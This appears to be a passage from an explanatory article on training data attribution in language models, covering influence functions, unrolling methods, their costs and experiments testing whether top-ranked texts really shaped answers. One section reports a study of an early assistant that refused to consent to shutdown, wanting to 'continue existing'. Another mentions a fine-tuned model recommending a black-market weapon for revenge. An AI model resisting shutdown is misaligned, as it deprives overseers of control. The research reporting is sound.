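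3. The mixed Hessian corrects for directions that many gradients share. Chang and colleagues estimated one matrix from training texts and one from the test queries, then blended them. Their queries followed templates such as "Carleton College is located in the following country", and texts that merely resembled a template kept turning up for different facts. The blend reduces the weight of about 1,000 directions that the queries have in common.
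4. Unit normalisation divides each list by its length, so that every text's list has a length of 1.

The mixed Hessian makes a text's score depend on which other queries the researchers included. Someone with a single question about the Space Needle has no other queries to include, but can use a matrix computed from the training texts alone, which performed only slightly worse.

Unit normalisation changes what the score measures. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0), a long web page's is (5, 12) and a short sentence's is (2, 0). The dot products are 5 and 2, so the page ranks first. Dividing them by the lengths of the two texts' gradients, 13 and 2, gives scores of 0.38 and 1, so the sentence ranks first. If the curvature is the same in both directions, removing the page would still change the query's loss more. The normalised score is higher for texts whose effect on the query is large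 relative to their effect on the model as a whole.

Unit normalisation made a large difference. Chang and colleagues tested the ten top-ranked texts for each query with their tail-patch test, which takes one more training step on a text and measures the change in the answer's probability. The average increase was 0.04 percentage points for texts ranked without unit normalisation or the mixed Hessian, 1.95 points with unit normalisation, and 2.11 points with both. Without normalisation, many of the top-ranked texts were long and irrelevant.

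Chang and colleagues note that this result is a little surprising, because normalisation penalises texts with large overall effects and the tail-patch test doesn't. They conclude that normalisation mainly removes noise. That is a good practical reason to normalise, but the resulting TrackStar score doesn't directly measure how far the answer's probability would fall without the text. An explanation can therefore use the scores to rank texts but shouldn't present them as amounts of influence.

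### Following a text through the training run

An influence function uses only the final model, so it can't distinguish a text used on the first day of training from one used in fine-tuning. Unrolling can, because it starts from the change that a text made to the parameters at the step where it was used, and calculates how each later step altered that change.

Suppose a model has one parameter, the step size is 0.1 and the loss has a curvature of 1. Each later step pulls the parameter back towards its best value and shrinks a training text's effect on it to 0.9 of what it was. After 10 steps 35% of the effect remains, and after 50 steps about 0.5%. If the curvature is only 0.01, each step leaves 99.9% of the effect, and 95% remains after 50 steps. An early text can therefore have a lasting effect in directions where the curvature is low.

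The same example shows where the influence function's correction comes from. If the model repeatedly takes a step on the same text, what remains of those steps adds up to 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1, which is 1 divided by the curvature. With a curvature of 0.01, the total is 100, but training takes a very long time to reach it, which is one reason stopping early matters.

Unrolling doesn't require training to have converged or the loss to have a single lowest point. But exact unrolling requires the parameters at every training step. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving it after each of 100,000 steps would take 1,600 terabytes.

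*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) offers a compromise called SOURCE. It divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the curvature as statistically constant within each one. The experiments used six checkpoints, which would take up 96 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. The segments can match the stages of training, so SOURCE can estimate separately what a text contributed in pretraining and in fine-tuning. In the paper's tests, it was better than earlier methods at predicting the effect of retraining without groups of examples, especially when training had stopped early or had several stages.

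Ilyas and Engstrom introduced another unrolling method, MAGIC, in 2025. Sindlinger and colleagues write that SOURCE and MAGIC could agree more closely with the leave-one-out effect, but left both out of their experiments because the methods scale poorly to many queries. Unrolling usually works backwards through the training run from one query's loss, so each new query requires repeating much of the work.

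### Training the model on its own answer

The influence formula is symmetric, so swapping the query and the training text leaves the product of the two gradients and the inverse Hessian unchanged. This suggests the shortcut of training the model on the answer and seeing which training texts that affects, instead of estimating how each training text affected the answer.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, do this in both directions. They take two copies of the model. One copy gets ten training steps that make the answer more likely, and the other gets ten steps that make it less likely. An approximate curvature correction limits the damage to everything else the models have learned. Each training text then gets a score:

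score = |loss on the text after training towards the answer − loss on the text after training away from it|

If a page about the 1962 fair has a loss of 2.30 under one copy of the model and 2.38 under the other (invented numbers), it scores 0.08. The method needs only each training text's loss under the two copies, not its gradient. But the score is the absolute difference, so a page with the wrong year could also rank high.

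The symmetry holds exactly only for the formula, which assumes small changes and fixed curvature. Berdoz and colleagues tested whether it also holds in real training. They trained a small model on 2 million tokens of literary text, removed the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked passages for an answer, and trained the model again. The loss on the answer rose more than when they removed the passages chosen by BM25, TrackStar or an embedding model. Retraining is the right kind of test, but the comparison covers only four answers. TrackStar also may not have been a strong competitor, because they ran it without its mixed Hessian, and its top ten texts did hardly better than random ones in their tail-patch test on Wikipedia.

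### What the calculations cost

Anders and colleagues report that scoring 100,000 documents for one prompt with EK-FAC took about an hour on 16 V100 graphics processors, for a model with about a billion parameters. Their full study, which covered 100 prompts and six models, took about 18 days. If the time grew in proportion to the number of documents, scoring the 3.2 billion documents behind OLMo-2-32B-Instruct for a single answer would take the same processors more than three and a half years, even with the much smaller model. OLMoTrace takes a few seconds on a machine with no graphics processor.

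The V100 is an old processor, and the software has improved. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that runs several of these methods on average 3.2 times as fast as its fastest competitor. Part of the gain comes from how it stores gradients. The gradient of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million numbers. The library can instead store the layer's inputs and output gradients for each token and multiply them when needed. For a 512-token text, this takes 4.2 million numbers and loses no accuracy. For texts longer than 2,048 tokens, the full gradient is smaller. The library estimates which form needs less calculation for each layer and operation.

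The library can run models with up to 110 billion parameters on four H200 processors. Each speed test covered only 512 passages, so the tests show that the calculation fits on the hardware, but not that it is practical to repeat for a whole training collection. The library can also record gradients during training, when the computer has to calculate them anyway. A company that set this up before training could avoid a separate pass through its data, but the gradients would come from a model that was still changing.

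Storing gradients avoids repeated computation but uses disk space. TrackStar's index takes up 87 terabytes for 365 million passages with 160 billion tokens, or about 540 bytes per token, compared with 7 for OLMoTrace's index. At TrackStar's rate, an index for 4.6 trillion tokens would need about 2,500 terabytes. The method of Berdoz and colleagues needs no such index, but it has to run two altered models over all the candidate texts for every new answer.

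Anders and colleagues suggest using a fast search, BM25, to pick out perhaps a thousand candidates, then ranking them with a slower influence function. If the time is proportional to the number of documents, scoring a thousand would take their 16 processors about half a minute. But BM25 will probably discard an influential text that shares few words with the answer, so the influence function will never score it. Grosse and colleagues found the same drawback in their own word filter.

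## What the most influential texts contain

An influence function scores every candidate text, but the score doesn't show what the text contains or why it would matter, so researchers have read the top-ranked texts themselves. The first large test was designed on the assumption that these texts would state the answer.

### A word search beats the gradients

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, set out to find the sentences from which a model had learned particular facts. They fine-tuned mT5, a language model from Google, on Wikipedia sentences that came with labels for the facts they state. They then picked facts that the model got wrong before this training and right after it, and checked how high each method ranked a sentence stating the fact. Their main measure was the mean reciprocal rank:

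mean reciprocal rank = average over all queries of 1 / (rank of the first supporting text)

A method that always puts a supporting text first scores 1, and one that always puts it fourth scores 0.25.

BM25, which doesn't use the model, scored 0.776. A search by representations scored 0.643, the gradient method TracIn 0.624, and the two together 0.677. The comparison even favoured the methods that use the model, because the researchers saved computation by having them rank only the supporting sentences, BM25's first 100 results, and about 200 others for each fact, whereas BM25 was scored on the full collection.

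Two features of the data put the gradient methods at a disadvantage. mT5 had already been trained on Wikipedia, so it may have partly learned many of the facts, which makes the gradients small. The questions also used much the same words as the sentences. Akyürek and colleagues therefore ran a second test with facts about invented things, each of which had several names, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV". On this test, TracIn scored a perfect 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.877.

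So gradients can identify the source of a fact that the model could have learned nowhere else. But facts on the web usually have many sources, and for these the scoring is flawed because it penalises a method whenever it ranks a text that doesn't state the fact highest, even if that text did more to produce the answer.

### Shared words in small models, shared themes in large ones

Grosse and colleagues ran influence functions on models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters and read the texts ranked most influential. They had no list of right answers to check these texts against. One query came from a conversation in which a user asked an early version of Anthropic's assistant to consent to being shut down. The assistant refused, saying it "would prefer to continue existing and learning".

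For the smallest model, the 20 most influential texts all share short phrases with the query and little else. One is about how Anglican churches in colonial America got used to existing without a bishop nearby. Another argues that an Israeli government without a majority has no right "to continue existing".

For the largest model, the most influential texts shared few words with the query but had similar themes. The top text was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, seems lonely and asks why the crew can't stay. The second was a story with no AI in it, about a man close to death who struggles to survive in the desert while a snake watches him.

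Other queries showed the same change, including a word problem about how many clips a girl sold. For the smallest model, an influential text was a legal document about whether some clips should have stopped a lift from falling. For the largest, an influential text explained why people's friends tend to have more friends than they do, with the sums worked out step by step. Anthropic also describes a test in which researchers translated the shutdown conversation into Korean and Turkish, then measured how much the ten top-ranked English texts influenced the translations. The influence increased with model size.

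For simple facts, by contrast, such as "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", the 100 top-ranked texts often contained the necessary information at every model size. When the query was a famous passage, such as the Gettysburg Address, all of the top 100 contained nearly the same words as the query. This suggests the method works, because the model must have learned the wording from texts like these.

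Grosse and colleagues usually left out texts whose scores came almost entirely from a handful of tokens, because these often seemed irrelevant. The published examples therefore look more relevant than the raw rankings. The researchers don't know whether the omitted texts are errors of the method or real influences. They applied the same filter to every model, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between small and large ones. Paid readers summarised the top texts for seven queries and found most of them relevant.

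No single text had much influence on an answer. Adding another copy of a text with a score of 1 would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7, while a score of 0.1 means an increase of about 10%. Across eight queries on the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. The scene with Hal is a good example of the kind of text behind the answer, but it isn't the answer's source.

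Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was probably imitating characters and descriptions from the training data. They saw nothing about complex planning among the most influential texts, which is evidence against the assistant having worked out that survival would serve some goal. But they call this evidence weak, because a model could learn to plan from many texts that each have a tiny influence.

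### The same fact in the wrong order

A text can state an answer in full and still have almost no estimated influence because of its word order. Grosse and colleagues noticed this pattern in their rankings and tested it with made-up sentences. For the query "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", many different wordings had a high influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence was much lower, and deleting the part about the presidency didn't change it, so the remaining influence came from the unusual name alone.

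Translation followed the same pattern. A text of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin translation query. When the Mandarin came first, the influence fell to 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin sentences alone.

The researchers suggest that a model processes the words it has read mainly in its lower layers and predicts the next ones in its upper layers. Training on "Zorald Pfaff was the first President" would then change how the model continues after the name, but do little to help it produce the name when asked who the first President was. They warn that real training might still let the model learn a fact in one order and use it in the other, in ways the scores don't capture.

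Suppose a web page says "The 1962 World Fair gave Seattle the Space Needle". A reader would accept this as evidence that the tower dates from 1962. But the page gives the date before the tower's name, so an influence function could rank it low for an answer that names the tower before the date.

### Stating a fact and teaching it

Chang and colleagues measured how far support and influence diverge. They trained their 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a public collection of web text containing 160 billion tokens, and drew up 5,415 factual queries, each with a prompt and the correct answer. They then compared four ways of ranking texts: BM25, an embedding model called Gecko, Park and colleagues' gradient method TRAK, and their own TrackStar. For each ranking, they checked whether the top ten texts included a supporting one, and used the tail-patch test to measure how much one more training step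 on a text raised the answer's probability.

In the first experiment, the methods searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences with labels for the facts they state.

| Texts | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25's top ten | 0.592 | 77.3% | 0.41 |
| Gecko's top ten | 0.620 | 79.4% | 0.31 |
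| TRAK's top ten | 0.001 | 0.1% | −0.02 |
| TrackStar's top ten | 0.365 | 49.6% | 0.90 |
| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | – | – | 0.52 |

BM25 and Gecko found a supporting sentence for nearly four facts in five, and TrackStar for only half. Yet TrackStar's sentences raised the answer's probability more than twice as much as BM25's. The sentences in the bottom row all state the fact, and their average effect is still well below TrackStar's, so the gap can't be explained just by BM25 mixing good sentences with bad ones. A fact had only 2.5 such sentences on average, so most of TrackStar's ten can't have been among them.

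Small tests can overstate how well a method works, as TRAK's results show. When Chang and colleagues gave TRAK only about 300 distracting sentences per fact, as in earlier studies, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401. With all 19.6 million sentences to choose from, its score was practically zero. They attribute the drop to TRAK correcting the gradients of whole texts instead of single tokens, and to its lack of unit normalisation.

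The second experiment searched C4 itself, so the candidates were the model's actual training texts. Another language model judged which passages supported a fact. (In a check by hand, it was wrong about 13% of the passages it had accepted and 11% of those it had rejected.)

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
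|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

All these queries used the correct answer, even when the model would have given a wrong one. But an explanation usually concerns an answer the model actually gave. Chang and colleagues also report the Wikipedia results for only the facts the model got right. The effects are smaller because the model already gives those answers a high probability, but the order is the same, with 0.69 points for TrackStar, 0.32 for the labelled sentences and 0.30 for BM25.

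The tail-patch test suits TrackStar because both concern a small change to the finished model. The test can also miss a page that taught the model a fact early on, so the results don't prove that supporting texts did little in the original training. They do show that a text stating a fact can change the finished model less than one that doesn't, and that a method that is good at finding supporting texts can be poor at finding influential ones, and vice versa.

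The gap narrows as models improve. Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters at different points in training. TrackStar ranked supporting texts higher for larger models and for those that had trained longer. This fits the findings of Grosse and colleagues. If a large model relies less on shared phrases and more on meaning, the texts related to a fact will more often state it. The trend may continue in today's much larger models, but three sizes give little basis for predicting how far.

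### Names, common answers and noise

Chang and colleagues sorted TrackStar's top ten passages from C4 by whether they stated the fact, mentioned both names in it, or mentioned only one. For facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 training passages, close to 40% of the top-ranked passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of a name. Across all the facts, 62% of the passages contained at least part of the answer.

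These are some of the passages that didn't state the fact, each with a guess at what the model could have learned from it:

| Answer | Influential passage | Possible lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa | A biography of another Alemayehu, a professor who writes about Ethiopia | People with this name are often Ethiopian |
| Disneyland is named after Walt Disney | A local history that says "Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw" | Places can take their names from people |
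| Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language was Dutch | A family record that gives his birthplace as Amsterdam | People from Amsterdam usually speak Dutch |
| Cadillac began in Detroit | An advertisement for a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia | None that anyone can see |

Only the Amsterdam record is anything like evidence for its answer. The passages about Alemayehu and Gerlaw City would make the model more likely to give the right answers, but they give a reader no reason to believe those answers. If the model knew nothing about Alemayehu Shumye, it may have guessed the city from his first name. Partial matches like these were more common for rare facts, which suggests that the model relied more on guessing for those facts.

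Texts that merely repeat a very common answer can also make the model more likely to give it. The model wrongly answered that "Présent" is in English, and one of the top passages for this answer repeats "Sorry, this entry is only available in" followed by various languages, always including English. The passage doesn't support the answer, but it may have made "English" a slightly more likely reply to any question about languages.

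Chang and colleagues also searched for texts behind 1,592 answers that didn't match the ones in their fact collection. They found passages supporting 28.5% of these answers, often because the model's answer was also correct. For instance, the collection lists Ricky Gervais as a comedian, and the model called him an actor. Most of the other passages matched only part of a name, so the model again seems to have been guessing.

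The podcast is harder to explain. Chang and colleagues treat such passages as noise and note that TrackStar sometimes favours long or repetitive texts, perhaps because many weak similarities add up. A reader who saw the podcast next to the answer about Cadillac couldn't tell whether it had influenced the answer in some strange way or the estimate was wrong.

### Procedures instead of answers

The most influential texts are of a different kind when a question needs reasoning. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) studied two models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers used EK-FAC to rank 5 million passages from the pretraining data by influence on 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. They then searched the top 500 passages for the answers.

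| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The larger model's figure for facts is probably lower because its questions were harder, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened. For reasoning, the researchers counted an answer as found even if its steps were spread over several passages. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, a keyword search of the collection found missing steps of the calculation in passages outside the top 500.

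The top-ranked passages for reasoning questions often showed how to solve that type of problem. Twenty of the questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. For 16 of them, the smaller model's top 100 passages included one that explained the method in formulas or computer code, and the larger model's top 100 did so for all 20. One of these passages was JavaScript code that calculates the equation of a line, and another was a multiple-choice question from a mathematics course.

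Eight passages accounted for all 51 appearances of the slope method in the larger model's rankings. More generally, a passage that was influential for one slope question tended to be influential for others with different numbers, while most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. To check whether this happened only because the slope questions looked alike, Ruis and colleagues wrote similar-looking questions that needed no reasoning, and the correlations mostly disappeared. Individual passages also influenced answers to reasoning questions less than answers to factual ones, relative to how much information the answer contained.

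Ruis and colleagues' findings make it less likely that the competition calculation came from the text OLMoTrace matched to it word for word. An explanation that showed a calculation with different numbers might be more accurate, though it would look less convincing.

Ruis and colleagues searched only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining data. They admit that the models might rely on rare passages that the sample missed, which would reverse their conclusion. They consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the passages they found were plainly about the right procedures. But they didn't search the fine-tuning data, where a model may see many worked solutions.

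### Influence on the words or on the idea

All of these rankings depend on what the researcher measures. Researchers usually measure the probability of the exact answer, including words that have little to do with what the reader wants explained. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) instead looked for a direction in the model's representations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", and estimated how much each training text strengthened the model's activity in that direction.

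Researchers fine-tuned models on half harmless data and half bad data, such as bad medical advice or extreme opinions. Training on narrow data like this can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. When asked how to get revenge, one model recommended a black-market weapon. Its answer also mentioned identity verification, privacy concerns and freedom of speech laws.

Kowal and colleagues grouped the training texts by subject with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's representations into recognisable features. The texts that most influenced the exact answer were about legal terms, tax relief and food. Those that most influenced the "evil" direction were about conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression, and nearly all of them came from the bad half of the data.

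Both lists are valid. The first concerns why the model wrote those particular words, several of which are about law. The second concerns why it gave vicious advice, which is what most people would want to know. On three of the four datasets, the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.37 to 0.45. When Kowal and colleagues removed the top-ranked texts and retrained the model, it became less "evil" with either method, though the scores based on the concept worked better. However, someone has to choose the concept first, and a researcher who looks for evil will get a list of texts related to evil.

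Grosse and colleagues had also found that the most influential texts depended on what they measured. For the sentence about inflation, the most influential texts for the lower and upper layers were about the Consumer Price Index. The top text for the middle layers was a general guide to economic indicators, such as house prices and consumer confidence. A reader's idea of where the answer came from would depend on which of these lists they saw.

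### When nobody can see why a text matters

Researchers can show that a text influences a model and still not know why. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes models that learned to misbehave from examples of bad advice. Training on examples with high influence scores made the models behave worse than training on those with low scores, so the scores reflected a real effect. But the researchers couldn't work out what the high-scoring examples had in common. Examples that were more wrong and more assertive tended to score higher, yet choosing examples by those qualities was less effective than choosing them by score. The top examples also differed from model to model, so an example's effect can't depend only on its text.

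*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports a milder version of this for unanswerable questions. Many of the training examples with the highest and lowest influence scores involved such questions, but they weren't the examples whose representations most strongly matched the idea of an unanswerable question. A search for the clearest cases would therefore have missed them.

*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) looked for texts that affect how sure a model says it is. Some of the influential texts had nothing to do with the question and only contained cues such as the word "confidence". For a model with 13 billion parameters, the kind of text that seemed to matter most depended on how many texts the researchers considered for each question. It was text about confidence when they considered only the top one, and text about the subject of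 the question when they averaged over the top ten.

A panel that shows only influential texts will therefore sometimes look broken even when it has identified them correctly, while one that shows only supporting texts will look right even when they did little to produce the answer. The song comment that Chang and colleagues found for Alemayehu Shumye, for example, thanks someone for posting "Addis Ababa Bete" by a singer called Alemayehu Eshete. It may well have helped the model connect the first name with the city, but an obituary would have been far more useful to a reader who wanted to know where Shumye died. Showing both would make sense, provided that the panel labels which one is meant as evidence and which as a possible cause.

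Sometimes the most influential texts are the obvious ones. *Small edits, large models* (2026) tested whether changes that animal advocates had made to Wikipedia could affect a model's values. The researchers trained a model on 236 documents, about half of them with the advocates' edits, and used MAGIC, which traces a text's effect through the training run. For 80 questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential documents were all edited ones in all five training runs, each of which used a different data order. For general questions, edited documents made up about half of the top ten, as they would by chance. However, the collection was tiny, and half of it was about animal welfare. In a web-sized collection, far more texts can affect an answer without being about its subject.

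## Whether the texts found are the ones that shaped the answer

The most direct way to check a ranking of training texts is to compare its scores with measured leave-one-out effects. Nobody can retrain a large model once per text, and even a tiny experiment takes a lot of computation. For *LoRIF* (2026), researchers trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on 1,024 Wikipedia passages and measured the effect of leaving out each of 50 passages picked at random. They repeated everything with 50 random seeds to average out the noise between training runs, for a total of 2,550 runs. Testing all 1,024 passages this way would have taken 51,250 runs.

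LoGRA, one of the methods tested, estimates influence from compressed gradients. Across 487 queries, its scores had an average correlation of about 0.36 with the measured effects. The scores therefore contain information about single texts, but with a correlation this weak, the top-ranked text could easily be the wrong one. The method may be somewhat better than this correlation implies, because some noise remains even after 50 runs.

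Testing random groups of texts takes less computation. The linear datamodeling score needs a hundred or more retrainings, but researchers can share the results. For example, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reuses published results from 100 retrainings of GPT-2, each on half of the data. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) still consider this approach infeasible beyond fairly small language models. The remaining options are to remove one large group of texts, assume in advance which texts matter, or check whether different methods pick the same texts.

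### Removing a known cause and looking for it

Sindlinger and colleagues chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and searched the training data for every sentence that had it. They trained one model on all the data and another on the data without those sentences. If the first model could handle the pattern and the second couldn't, the removed sentences had presumably taught it. They then ran influence functions on the first model to see whether those sentences ranked highest.

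For grammar, they trained models of the GPT-2 type on up to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text and tested them on pairs of sentences, one correct and one not. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. For each pair that only the model with the full data got right, the researchers ranked 5 million training sentences by the difference between two influence scores:

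influence contrast = influence on the correct sentence − influence on the incorrect sentence

They used three methods: TrackStar, K-FAC (EK-FAC without its eigenvalue correction) and GradSim, which compares gradients without correcting for curvature. For each pattern, the table gives the best method's results on the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

| Correct sentence (incorrect version) | Accuracy with full data | Accuracy with the pattern removed | Top ten sentences that had the pattern | BM25's top ten |
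|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars (There are all cars) | 98.1% | 91.3% | up to 86% | lower |
| Which girls ran? (Which ran girls?) | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% | about the same |
| I'm not playing anymore (I'm playing anymore) | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% | lower |
| The boy hurt himself (The boy hurt herself) | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |

The best result, 86%, is for the pattern whose removal did the least harm. The second model still got 91.3% of these pairs right, perhaps because the filter had missed some sentences, so the 86% is based on the few pairs where the removal made a difference. For "himself" and "herself", removing the sentences left the model guessing, which is strong evidence that those sentences had taught it the pattern, yet they made up only 30% of the top ten.

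BM25's perfect score for the same pattern is less impressive than it looks, because the two sentences in each pair differ by only one word. Subtracting their BM25 scores leaves only the score for that word. The search for the texts that taught the model to use "himself" therefore becomes a search for sentences containing "himself", which are the sentences the researchers had removed.

The other 70% of the influence functions' choices aren't necessarily wrong either. Many were related sentences such as "the boy hurt his knee", which could help a model learn that a later word refers back to the boy. Models trained on less text had more sentences with the exact pattern in their top ten, so a lower share of these may partly mean that a model has learned from a wider range of sentences.

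The contrast also requires an incorrect sentence. When the researchers ranked sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone, the results were similar for "there" and "which", but this wasn't enough for "anymore" and "himself". Someone explaining "1962" would therefore sometimes have to choose an alternative to compare it with, and the choice changes the question. The texts that made the model rank 1962 above 1961 may not be the ones that made it rank 1962 above 1889.

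### The same test with facts

Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. From a collection of facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", they kept only the 3,221 whose two names occur together at least ten times in the data. They counted a fact as known if a model ranked the right answer above every other candidate in three different wordings. For each known fact, they removed all the sentences they could find that mentioned both names. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one, unless that name was very common.

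Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The second model got 261 facts wrong that the first had got right, so it must also have got about 160 right that the first had got wrong. The researchers attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. For example, with the sentences about Warsaw gone, the model can answer "Prague" for the capital of the Czech Republic. But they trained each model only once and gave the two models their texts in different orders, so some of the gains and losses may be due to chance. If so, the removed sentences may have had little to do with some of the 261 facts, which would make this an unfair test of influence functions.

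At most 26% of the top ten sentences for these facts named both entities. For the model trained on openly licensed text, where only 52 facts qualified, the figure was at most 35%. Both figures are far above chance, since such sentences were a tiny fraction of more than 5 million candidates. But the panel would usually not show a reader where the fact appeared in the model's training text.

With K-FAC, 66% of the top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model named only one of the two entities, such as a sentence about Paris that never mentions France. Only 19% named both. Some of the sentences counted above were also among the 22% that were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these fragments to unit normalisation, which makes a single name count for more in a very short text. A few sentences contained only the relation, such as "capital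 of", and neither name.

Some of the sentences that name only one of the two entities may be causes of the answer, like the biography of a different Alemayehu that Chang and colleagues found. Sindlinger and colleagues had removed many of these one-name sentences along with the ones that named both entities, but they didn't count the one-name sentences as successes when scoring the rankings. So the 26% is a fair measure of how often influence functions find a sentence that could state the fact, but it probably understates how often they find one that helped teach it.

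The comparison with BM25 also depends on how sentences are ranked. Influence functions beat BM25 on facts when the ranking used the score for a true statement, such as "Paris is in France", minus the score for a false one, such as "Paris is in Germany". The subtraction hurts BM25 because it cancels out "Paris", leaving a search for "France" without "Paris". BM25 did much better when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct answer alone.

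Among the influence methods, K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was the weakest. All the models were small by current standards, so the percentages may not hold for a current chatbot.

### Removing the texts that a method picked

Sindlinger and colleagues counted only sentences with the property they had removed as successes. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the sentences that would be failures by that standard.

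In one study, researchers trained five models with 67 million parameters each on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, and studied 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they ranked the sentences by influence, removed the 60,000 most influential ones that did not contain the pattern itself (about 2.5% of the data), and trained the model again. Each new model had the same starting parameters as the old one and was trained on the remaining sentences in the same order, which eliminates much of the usual random variation between training runs. For comparison, they also removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words.

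Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for every pattern in every model. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing the sentences that BM25 ranked highest, so the influence functions were measuring more than shared words.

The effect was also specific to each pattern. Removing the sentences chosen for a pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, while removing those chosen for a different pattern lowered it by 0.3, so the influential sentences can't just have been good general training material.

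One test pair began "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate" and ended in either "themselves" or "itself". An influential sentence for this pattern was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It shows the same agreement without the clause between the noun and the verb that makes the test sentence difficult. Sentences with the full pattern made up at most 34.1% of the 60,000 most influential, and less than 19% for 14 of the 15 patterns.

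For the five patterns with enough examples, Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 sentences containing the pattern, which did less harm than removing influential sentences without it. The comparison is a little uneven because they chose the sentences with the pattern at random and the others for their high influence scores. Still, it is good evidence that the most obvious examples of something aren't always the ones a model depends on most.

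This is probably the most convincing evidence from experiments with language models so far that influence functions find real causes, but the largest losses were mostly for patterns the models had barely learned, including one with an accuracy of 31% before the removal. The test sentences came from templates, so the removal may partly have changed how the models handled those templates. The experiment also removed 60,000 sentences at a time, whereas an explanation shows perhaps five, so it doesn't establish that the top five matter more than the next five. Dai and colleagues warn that it doesn't validate the size of the scores either.

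Removing highly ranked texts doesn't always change a model's behavior much. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on a model with 160 million parameters that produced toxic language. Removing the 10% of documents that EK-FAC ranked most influential for toxicity reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

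When the researchers scored whole documents, some scored highly because they contained toxic passages, but others did so because they shared words like "the" with the toxic answers or had a few odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers instead scored individual tokens and suppressed about 2% of them during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. An explanation that shows an entire web page may therefore show the right page without identifying the few words that mattered.

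Matlin and colleagues also warn against reading too much into a pattern among the top-ranked texts. If they all come from cookery forums, the subject might matter, but so might the source, the layout or some shared vocabulary. Finding out which of these mattered takes another experiment that changes one at a time.

### Benchmarks that assume the right texts

Most benchmarks avoid retraining by deciding in advance which texts should be influential. Li and colleagues did this in their test with 20 harmful fine-tuning examples. RepSim nearly always ranked one of them first for a harmful answer. The three gradient methods they tested did well only when half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful.

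| Harmful share of the examples | Gradient methods, Llama 2 | RepSim, Llama 2 | Gradient methods, Mistral | RepSim, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% | 82.5–92.5% | 100% |
| 25% | 29.2–52.5% | 97.5% | 7.5–35.0% | 98.3% |
| 8% | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% | 10.0–21.2% | 96.0% |

For the answer about insider trading, one gradient method ranked advice on recycling paper first. The other two gave the top rank to an explanation of linear regression that used the size of a pizza.

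In the bottom row, picking an example at random would be right about 8% of the time, so a score of 0.1% is far worse than guessing. A method that was only noisy would score close to 8%. One likely explanation is that a few harmless examples had very large gradients and ranked first for nearly every query, a problem that unit normalisation is meant to reduce. If so, the result is a serious warning about these particular methods but weaker evidence against influence functions in general.

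Li and colleagues offer several explanations. One concerns damping, the constant that researchers add to the curvature. If the true curvature is close to zero in most directions, the constant outweighs it, and dividing by the total rescales the scores but hardly changes their order. This fits the results well, since LiSSA, one of the methods with a curvature correction, often scored almost the same as the method without one.

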